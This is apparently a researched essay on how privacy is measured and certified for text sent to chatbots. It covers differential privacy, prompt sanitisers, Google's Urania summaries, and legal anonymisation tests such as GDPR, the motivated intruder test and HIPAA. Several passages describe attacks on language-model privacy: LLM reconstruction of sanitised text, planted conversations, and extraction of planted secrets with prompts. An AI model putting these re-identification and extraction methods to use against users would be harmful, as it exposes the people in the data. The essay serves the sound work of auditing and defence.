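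Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have epilepsy, after adding a random whole number, positive or negative, to the count. Each step away from zero makes the number less likely by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. If the true count is 41 with Dana's record and 40 without it, any published figure is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely in one case as in the other. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and about 14 when it is 0.1. An error of 14 would spoil a count of 40 but hardly affect a count of 40,000, so differential privacy works best on large datasets.

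The $\delta$ allows for rare failures. It has to be tiny because the "name and shame" mechanism, which publishes each person's full record with probability 1 in 1,000, satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.001$.

Annamalai and colleagues describe the definition as a limit on how well any adversary can tell two such datasets apart. To see why it covers every adversary, take $\delta = 0$ and consider the odds an attacker would give that Dana's record is in the data. By Bayes' rule,

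$$\text{odds after the release} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{odds before the release}.$$

The odds before the release already account for whatever the attacker knows, which may include every other patient's record, so the nurse gains no special advantage. The limit also holds whatever program the attacker uses to analyse the output, even a language model that doesn't exist yet, because no analysis can remove noise the attacker doesn't know. The ambiguity sets of Conformal Privacy Auditing, by contrast, depend on one particular attacker's scores. A second release weakens the limit predictably, since the two values of $\varepsilon$ add up.

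Differential privacy does not prevent inferences from general facts. If hospital statistics show that nearly everyone on levetiracetam has epilepsy, anyone who knows that Dana takes it can guess her illness. The statistics would be practically the same without her record, so leaving it out would not have protected her. Differential privacy limits only the extra risk from including her record.

### How strong is the limit?

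If the attacker starts with even odds about whether Dana's record was used, the odds afterwards are at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1. The attacker's guess is therefore right with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

The table gives this limit for several values of $\varepsilon$, along with the limit for an attacker who at first saw only a 1% chance that her record was there.

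| $\varepsilon$ | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 51.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

A certificate with $\varepsilon = 8$ can be valid and still rule out almost nothing. The real risk may be much lower than the bound, because proofs allow for the worst case, but the certificate does not guarantee this. Anyone who reads that a product uses differential privacy therefore needs to know the value of $\varepsilon$ and what counts as one record.

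### What an attack can prove about ε

An auditor can test a claimed $\varepsilon$ by running the procedure many times with Dana's record and many times without it. An attacker sees each output and guesses whether the record was there. Suppose the attacker answers yes in a share $a$ of the runs with the record and a share $b$ of the runs without it. The definition requires $a \le e^{\varepsilon} b + \delta$, so

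$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{a-\delta}{b} .$$

If $a$ is 40%, $b$ is 5% and $\delta$ is negligible, then $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.1, sampling error aside. If the developers had claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 1, their proof or code would have to contain a mistake.

If the attack fails, $a$ and $b$ are about equal and the formula gives $\varepsilon \ge 0$, which is true of every procedure. Another attack might have done better, so a failed audit can't prove that $\varepsilon$ is small.

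If an attack makes no wrong guesses in 1,000 runs of each kind, the rule of three still allows error rates of up to 0.3%. The audit would therefore show only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 5.8, even if the procedure provided no privacy protection.

### Encryption and noise for a single prompt

A prompt is one person's text, so it can't be hidden among other records. Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues address this case in *Prϵϵmpt*, a paper at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Their program runs on the user's device, where a named entity recogniser first labels the sensitive values.

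A language model can usually work with any name, card number or similar value in the right format, so the program encrypts each one into something that looks like another value of the same type. In the researchers' example, the social security number 055-46-6168 becomes 569-83-4469. A secret key on the device recovers the originals in the reply, so the program, unlike SurrogateShield, doesn't have to store a list of replacements. But each user has one key, and the encryption as described always turns the same name into the same substitute, so the provider could tell that several prompts mention the same person.

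Ages and salaries often affect the answer, so the program adds noise to them instead. A salary of $12,000 a month might become $11,500. The noise satisfies metric differential privacy, in which the limit depends on the distance $d$ between two possible values $x$ and $x'$:

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon d(x,x')} \Pr[M(x') \in S] .$$

The further apart two values are, the easier they are to tell apart. The longer version of *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) uses $\varepsilon = 1$ for ages in a translation test. At that setting, an attacker choosing between the ages 50 and 51 is right at most 73.1% of the time, but the limit rises to 99.97% for 50 and 58. By the paper's formula, the program would send a 50-year-old's age unchanged about 24% of the time and within five years of the truth about 94% of the time. That may be enough protection for someone hiding their exact age, but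 not for someone hiding that they are middle-aged.

The guarantee for the whole program is defined by a game in which an attacker chooses two prompts, receives a sanitised version of one and guesses which it was. The attacker's advantage is twice the success rate, minus one, so it is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for certainty. The main theorem limits the advantage to $e^{l\varepsilon}$ plus a negligible amount, where $l$ is the largest difference between the values that receive noise. This limit is always at least 1, which is the largest advantage possible, so the theorem as printed doesn't restrict the attacker at all. The inequality for the noise gives a usable limit, which for a single value is $(e^{l\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{l\varepsilon}+1)$, or 0.46 when $l\varepsilon = 1$.

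The two prompts in the game must also be identical except for the values the program changes, so the guarantee covers only those values. The proof assumes that the recogniser finds every sensitive value, and a further theorem counts each missed value as leaked. In the longer version, the recogniser found 96% of the values in the sentences for translation and 92% of the names in summaries of books and films. The summaries had about eight names each, so if the misses were independent, about half of the summaries would still have contained at least one real name.

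Roy Chowdhury and colleagues leave protecting the meaning of the whole prompt for future work. Their example is "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage", in which no single word is sensitive.

The noise also makes answers less accurate. On questions about company finances, GPT-4o's median error was 4% with $\varepsilon = 1$ and 40% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, compared with zero on the original figures.

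### Does an invented value reveal the real one?

SurrogateShield's developer argues that no model can recover a real value from a random substitute. Let $v$ be the real value, $v'$ the invented one and $c$ the rest of the message. If the program chooses $v'$ without regard to $v$, then

$$\Pr[v \mid v', c] = \Pr[v \mid c] .$$

An attacker therefore learns nothing from the invented value beyond what the rest of the message reveals. This argument is sound and applies to every attacker, as a certificate should, but it covers only values that the program replaces independently of the originals.

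One of the program's rules breaks that condition. When a user asks about something like nearby pharmacies, Jathanna has the program shift the house number in an address by 2 to 8 in either direction, so that the answer stays useful. An attacker who knows this rule can narrow the original to 14 numbers and guess correctly at least 7% of the time. If the message mentions a sensitive topic such as HIV or domestic violence, the program uses full replacement instead.

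The independence argument also doesn't apply to values that the program misses, such as the landlord's name, Mr Thompson, in the developer's own example. In its test, the detector found 98.7% of personal names, and no full name got through. Names in real messages may be harder to detect, and the argument gives no information about how often the program misses them.

The largest gap is $\Pr[v \mid c]$ itself, which can be high before the attacker looks at the invented value. Jathanna gives the example of a user who mentions being the only radiologist at a hospital, and calls this a fundamental limitation of sanitisers that work by recognising names. The invented name Carol Brandt reveals nothing about Dana Whitfield, so the attacker can ignore it and search for bassoon teachers in harbour towns.

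### Protecting every word

A sanitiser could avoid the problem of missed values by randomising every word. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) examines four methods that replace words at random, favouring similar ones. "Bassoon" might become "clarinet" or stay the same. Three methods can change any word, and the fourth changes only the words it rates as most sensitive.

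The $\varepsilon$ values for each word add up over the text, so at 3 per word, Dana's original 26-word message would have a total of 78. That is a valid guarantee for the whole message, but its limit on a fifty-fifty guess is so close to 100% that it has no practical value.

For a single word the total is still 3, before allowing for the distance between words. But this total limits only what the attacker can learn from that word's replacement. If "teach", "orchestra" and "reed" remain elsewhere in the text, a reader can guess "bassoon" or "oboe" from general knowledge. Replacing words one for one also reveals the length of the original.

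Meisenbacher and colleagues had language models reconstruct the original texts from sanitised Yelp reviews, mental health forum posts and Enron emails, and tested whether an attacker could identify each text's author. The models could recover some of the original meaning, and in some settings the reconstruction helped the attacker. In others, it protected the author better than the sanitised text did, perhaps because the model replaced traces of the author's style with its own. The reconstructed text was also always more coherent than the sanitised one. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that users run such a reconstruction themselves before releasing a text.

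These attacks are consistent with the mathematical guarantee, and they succeeded because it was weak enough to allow them. Reconstruction processes the output, so it cannot increase $\varepsilon$, whether an attacker or the user does it.

### A guarantee for summaries of many conversations

Urania, Google's differentially private counterpart to Clio, also starts by turning notes on the conversations into embeddings. It then finds cluster centres with a differentially private algorithm, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre and adds noise to the size of each cluster. It skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold.

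For each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A language model then writes the summary from these keywords alone. Liu and colleagues prove that the total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the $\varepsilon$ values for the centres, the sizes and the keyword counts. If the developers draw up the keyword list from private conversations, that step needs its own privacy protection.

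The guarantee doesn't depend on whether the models follow instructions, because the model that writes the summary never receives a conversation. The guarantee also covers the attack on Clio that used planted conversations, since the definition allows the attacker to know or write every conversation except the target's.

But the guarantee applies only to the published summaries, and the company's own models still process the full conversations. It protects one conversation at a time, so for somebody with ten conversations in the data, the limit is ten times $\varepsilon$. It also protects the people who wrote the conversations but not the people they wrote about, so a summary may mention a politician's illness if hundreds of users discuss it.

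This protection makes the summaries less informative to an analyst. It removes topics that only a few people discuss, and a summary can't include details that the keywords don't convey. Noise can also lift an empty cluster above the threshold, and Urania then gives it random keywords and summarises a topic that nobody discussed.

Google has used the system on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images, as Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) describe in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*. They report a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.04 for all their aggregate statistics, which means the statistics can raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to at most about 51%. If this bound applies to each conversation separately, as in the original design, the limit for a user with 25 conversations in the sample would be 73.1%.

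Tucker-Ray and colleagues add that evaluators in the original tests preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without privacy protection. This suggests that the summaries read well, but this preference doesn't measure how many small topics were lost. *SHIP* (2026), a later system, considers five methods with strict differential privacy, including Urania.

A sanitiser for individual messages can't achieve the same result this way. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.04 for a whole message, the provider would receive nearly the same text whether Dana had asked about her employer or about the weather, so the reply would be useless to her.

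### Checking one leak and ruling out all of them

In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) study whether developers could instead take an ordinary program and prove that it never leaks. They consider language models that hold a secret, and they fix the set of allowed prompts, the way the model chooses its words and a test for whether an output counts as a leak.

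Anyone can check a claimed leak by running the prompt. Ruling out leaks by testing would require running every prompt, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten pieces.

Feng and Stiller show that there is probably no general shortcut for proving that a model never leaks. They describe a model that reveals its secret exactly when the prompt encodes a solution to a given logic puzzle, so proving that it never leaks means proving that the puzzle has no solution. For models whose output involves no randomness, deciding whether a leak exists is NP-complete and certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete. Every leak-free model could have a short proof that is quick to check only if NP and co-NP were equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

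When the output is random, a certificate limits the probability of a leak for every prompt. A single leak does not refute it, since a prompt that leaks once in a thousand runs is within a limit of 1%. Exact certification is even harder in general, because the verifier has to count how many of the random choices lead to a leak.

These results concern the worst case, and some restricted models are easy to certify, such as one that processes short stretches of text separately and combines them in a single final step. Certification becomes hard again with two layers that each process the whole text, and today's language models have dozens of layers. The same difficulty applies to a sanitiser, with the user's messages in place of the prompts. Urania avoids this difficulty because its designers built the noise into the procedure, so the proof doesn't require an analysis of the language model.

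If a set of prompts is small enough, testing all of them can show whether any produces a leak. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in language models and, for each secret, ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set. In 30 cases, at least one prompt produced a leak. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in 41% of those cases on average. If only one prompt leaks, a sample of that size misses it 94% of the time.

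A zero attack success rate across all 4,096 prompts certifies the sanitiser only for those prompts, that model, that definition of a leak and that way of running the test. When Feng and Stiller ran the prompts in batches instead of one at a time, the verdict on the full set changed in one of 48 cases.

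## How should a zero be reported, and what do legal tests require?

Most developers cannot prove a limit that holds for every attacker or test every possible message, and privacy law does not require them to. The legal question is generally whether identification is likely enough to matter, not whether it is impossible. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining de-identification* that the reason for removing identifiers is legal rather than technical, because privacy law regulates data that identifies people.

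### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people are identifiable if someone could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidance on this phrase, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under the draft, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant for data to count as anonymous, but it need not be zero. The likelihood may be insignificant because identification is impossible, is against the law, or would take too much time, money and labour.

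Depending on who could obtain the data, the possible attackers include rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists and criminals. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would try to re-identify people, since motives change and people sometimes identify someone by accident. It does not treat a contract that forbids re-identification as equivalent to a legal ban.

The guidance also implies that a test that counts only recovered names is too narrow. An attacker can identify someone without learning their name, by distinguishing them from everyone else in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. The EDPB's example is a street on which only one person is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog. "The only bassoon teacher in this harbour town" would identify Dana in the same way.

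One successful attack can be enough to show that a dataset is not anonymous, because the likelihood of success has to be insignificant for every person in it. But the attacker must have good reason to trust the result. If someone infers the salaries of all a company's staff, gets one right and cannot tell which, the EDPB does not count the attack as effective. By that reasoning, the two correct matches in the HIPAA field test might not count, since they were mixed in with 18 wrong ones. Inferences that anyone could draw from general knowledge also do not count, which is the legal counterpart of subtracting the guessing baseline.

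A zero can support a claim of anonymity if the attacker in the test had the means a real recipient would have, including help from others. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company's business partner lacks the skill to re-identify people but could easily hire a specialist, so the company has to consider what the specialist could do. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster. A zero from Claude Haiku working on one message at a time would therefore be weak evidence of anonymity.

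### The same data, different recipients

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's highest court considered how much depends on the recipient. The case, summarised by the court in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), followed the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they should be compensated. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names.

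The court ruled that the comments related to their writers because they expressed the writers' personal opinions, as the law firm Clifford Chance explains in *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). It also ruled that the SRB's duty to disclose who would receive people's data depended on the SRB's own position when it collected the comments. Coded data may or may not be personal for the recipient, depending on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*.

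A sanitised message can therefore be anonymous to a stranger but personal data for the company that runs the chatbot, because the company has the user's account records. A trial in which the attacker lacks those records does not test whether the company, which receives the message, could identify the user.

These rules may still change. The EDPB took comments on its draft until 30 October 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The EU is also revising the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed in October to keep the existing definition of personal data and must still negotiate with the European Parliament.

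### The motivated intruder and the two HIPAA routes

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, by Grötzner and Tippe, describes the intruder as a competent person with access to the internet, public records and AI tools. The intruder starts without prior knowledge of the target, and the regulator does not assume hacking skills or a willingness to commit burglary.

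An organisation can run this test as an attack trial by hiring someone to play the intruder. A zero would count in the sanitiser's favour if the intruder had searched the web, had enough time and had tried to identify people. Haiku only tried to recover replaced words. The Imperial College audit of Anthropic's summaries comes much closer to this test, because its testers did try to identify people. But because the intruder starts with no prior knowledge, even a good result is weak evidence that colleagues and relatives couldn't identify someone.

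In the United States, HIPAA gives holders of medical records two ways to de-identify them. Under Safe Harbor, they remove the 18 listed kinds of detail and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient. Safe Harbor does not require testing the data against attacks, so a zero attack success rate does not help an organisation comply. A successful attack could make it non-compliant, because it would then know that someone can identify a patient from the remaining information.

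The other route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical training must find only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify a patient from the data and other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. An attack trial can be part of the evidence for that finding if it imitates what the recipient could do and uses records like those to be released.

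The rule gives no number for "very small", so the expert also has to justify the size of the test. For comparison, the cautious estimate in the HIPAA field test was a risk below 0.22%. Showing with 95% confidence that a particular attack succeeds less often than that would take about 1,360 independent attempts without a success, compared with the 196 attempts in SurrogateShield's test.

### A language model as the intruder

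Grötzner and Tippe (*Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026) turned the motivated intruder test into written instructions for a language model. The instructions use the GDPR's definition of personal data and German law's definition of trade secrets. Their privacy gateway, a sanitiser, rewrites prompts before they leave an organisation.

The model first deletes sensitive details that the question does not need. It replaces names and confidential details with invented ones (Project Titan becomes Project Atlas) and makes other details vaguer (the University of Oxford becomes "a leading UK university"). If it estimates that fewer than five real people or organisations still fit the description, it deletes more. It then rereads the whole prompt for combinations of details that could still identify someone.

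The test used 127 prompts. Of these, 75 came from public collections, 25 were synthetic prompts full of personal details and trade secrets, and 27 were deliberately difficult. A human expert and a language model each labelled the sensitive information, with the model voting five times on each prompt. A second expert reviewed their disagreements. People also judged how much the sanitising had damaged the chatbot's answers.

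| Result over the 127 prompts | Gateway | Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data that identifies someone by itself, removed | 100% | 52.6% |
| Trade secrets revealed by context, removed | 89.9% | 3.1% |
| Answers with severe loss of usefulness | 18.1% | 22.0% |
| Answers with moderate loss of usefulness | 15.0% | 20.5% |

The 100% result is also a count of zero failures, because no identifier of that kind remained. Even if all 127 prompts had contained such an identifier, the 95% upper bound on the gateway's failure rate would be 2.3%.

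In the 27 difficult prompts, the gateway removed 81.6% of the personal data. Every failure was a request for career advice that included a detailed biography. One described a doctoral student in Germany who worked on industrial cybersecurity, with a particular publication history. The human experts could not agree on how many people might fit this description.

Nobody ran a web search, which might have settled the question. The only stand-in for an intruder is the model's estimate, based on what it learned in training, of how many people fit a description. Grötzner and Tippe acknowledge that agents searching public records would be more realistic. The results are good evidence that the gateway detects far more than Presidio does, but they don't show that a motivated intruder would fail.

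The gateway also permits some attribute inference by design, since it may leave a medical condition in the prompt once the text no longer points to a person. The three smaller models that ran on an ordinary graphics card could not do the gateway's task reliably, so the experiment used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a stand-in for a future local model. An organisation that copied this arrangement today would send its unsanitised prompts to Google.

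### Testing for a particular use

With the gateway, 28% of answers to the synthetic prompts suffered a severe loss of usefulness, compared with 16% with Presidio. In one case, the gateway replaced the name of a photo-editing program but kept the error code, which meant nothing without the name. On the difficult prompts, the gateway did better than Presidio, with severe losses in 15% of answers compared with 41%.

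*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should test privacy tools separately for each application. Of the 31 papers on protecting prompts that it reviews, over three-quarters proposed a single method meant for every use of a language model. More than half did not discuss their method's limitations. All 11 publicly available tools in the review were for general chatbot use.

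Ganesh and colleagues describe three invented users and consider sanitising suitable only for Tao, who wants help with casual emails. The other two are Avery, who is planning for a marathon and wants to avoid targeted advertising, and Sasha, who works with confidential company documents. A zero success rate for recovering names would be relevant to Tao, who mainly wants to avoid sharing unnecessary identifying details. It would do little to reassure Avery, because an advertiser can use the marathon plans without knowing a name.

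Ganesh and colleagues also make the stronger claim that no single tool can ever have all the properties users want. For example, they argue that a tool flexible enough for every situation would require too much expertise from its users. This is plausible, but they argue from known trade-offs and do not prove it. They did not test any tools on their three users' tasks, and they say the point at which sanitising becomes a problem for someone like Tao is poorly understood.

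Developers can build one sanitiser for everybody and still test it and report its results separately for each application. They have good reason to do so, because the attack by Pham and colleagues worked far better on coding conversations than on general ones.

To the objection that an imperfect general tool is better than none, Ganesh and colleagues reply that people who trust such a tool may share more than they otherwise would. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on how users behave, which the review did not measure. Clear limits on what the developer claims would help either way.

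In May 2026, the chair of the EDPB warned that the measures planned for anonymising Google search data before rival search engines receive it might not be sufficient in other circumstances (Talus, 2026). The chair also urged the European Commission to evaluate the measures' practical effect and monitor them closely.

### What a zero is good for

A zero helps detect regressions, which are faults that an update introduces into a working program. SurrogateShield's developer can repeat the same 196 attempts after every change. The test would almost certainly reveal an update that made 5% of values leak to Haiku, but would probably miss a leak of 0.1%.

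Developers can also compare sanitisers by running the same attack on each one's output from the same texts. The attack has to be strong enough to succeed against at least one sanitiser, and the comparison should include how useful the sanitised texts remain.

Easy tests are a cheap way to reject bad sanitisers. If Haiku can recover names from the message alone, the developer can fix the sanitiser before paying to test it against agents with web search. Passing an easy test is a reason to run a harder one.

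### SurrogateShield's zero as a full claim

For any of these uses, other people need to know what the test involved. A full version of "0% attack success" for SurrogateShield could read as follows, where X and Y are figures the developer would need to supply.

In a test published in June 2026, Claude Haiku recovered none of 196 personal values after SurrogateShield sanitised the 100 messages containing them. Claude Sonnet wrote the messages about invented people. Haiku saw each sanitised message and the types of value replaced, but had no other information about the writer. An attempt succeeded only if Haiku's answer contained the exact value, ignoring capitalisation. The 95% upper bound on this attacker's success rate for similar messages is 1.52% if the attempts are independent, and 2.95% if all attempts on a message succeed or fail together. Guessing without the message would almost never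 produce a full name or social security number, but would produce the right place name X% of the time. When Presidio sanitised the same messages, Haiku recovered 3 of the 196 values. Replies to the sanitised messages were as useful as replies to the originals in Y% of cases. The test did not measure re-identification or attribute inference, or include attackers with web search or the provider's records.

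The developer should also publish the exact versions of the program and models, the attacker's prompt and the test messages, so others can repeat the test. The EDPB likewise advises organisations to keep records of how they tested data they consider anonymous.

A lawyer could see from this version that the result does not satisfy the motivated intruder test, because Haiku never tried to identify anyone. An engineer could still use the result as a baseline for the next update.

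### What retesting can and cannot repair

The claim includes a date because attackers improve and more information becomes public. For the same reason, the EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically, and some experts who certify medical data under HIPAA put an expiry date on their findings. If identification becomes likely enough to matter, the data counts as personal again, and whoever controls it is accountable for any further processing.

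Retesting works well for a guard in use, because the developer can improve it or switch it off if an attack succeeds. New models, changes to the program and new uses for it are all reasons to repeat the test.

If data fails a retest after it has been released, the publisher can stop further downloads, delete its own copy and tell the people affected, but it cannot delete copies that other people have made. If researchers instead analyse the data on the publisher's servers, as Narayanan and Shmatikov suggested to Netflix, the publisher can close their access, though they will keep what they have already learned.

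Before releasing data, publishers therefore need to allow for better attackers in the future. The EDPB recommends a safety margin so that the assessment still holds as attackers' capabilities grow. In a trial, this could mean giving the attacker a stronger model or more background information than any expected recipient has today.

Messages to a chatbot are similar, except that the provider may promise to delete them. Deletion after 30 days would leave later attackers with less data, but users cannot be sure that it will happen. Grötzner and Tippe point out that litigation has forced OpenAI to suspend its normal deletion and keep logs as possible evidence.
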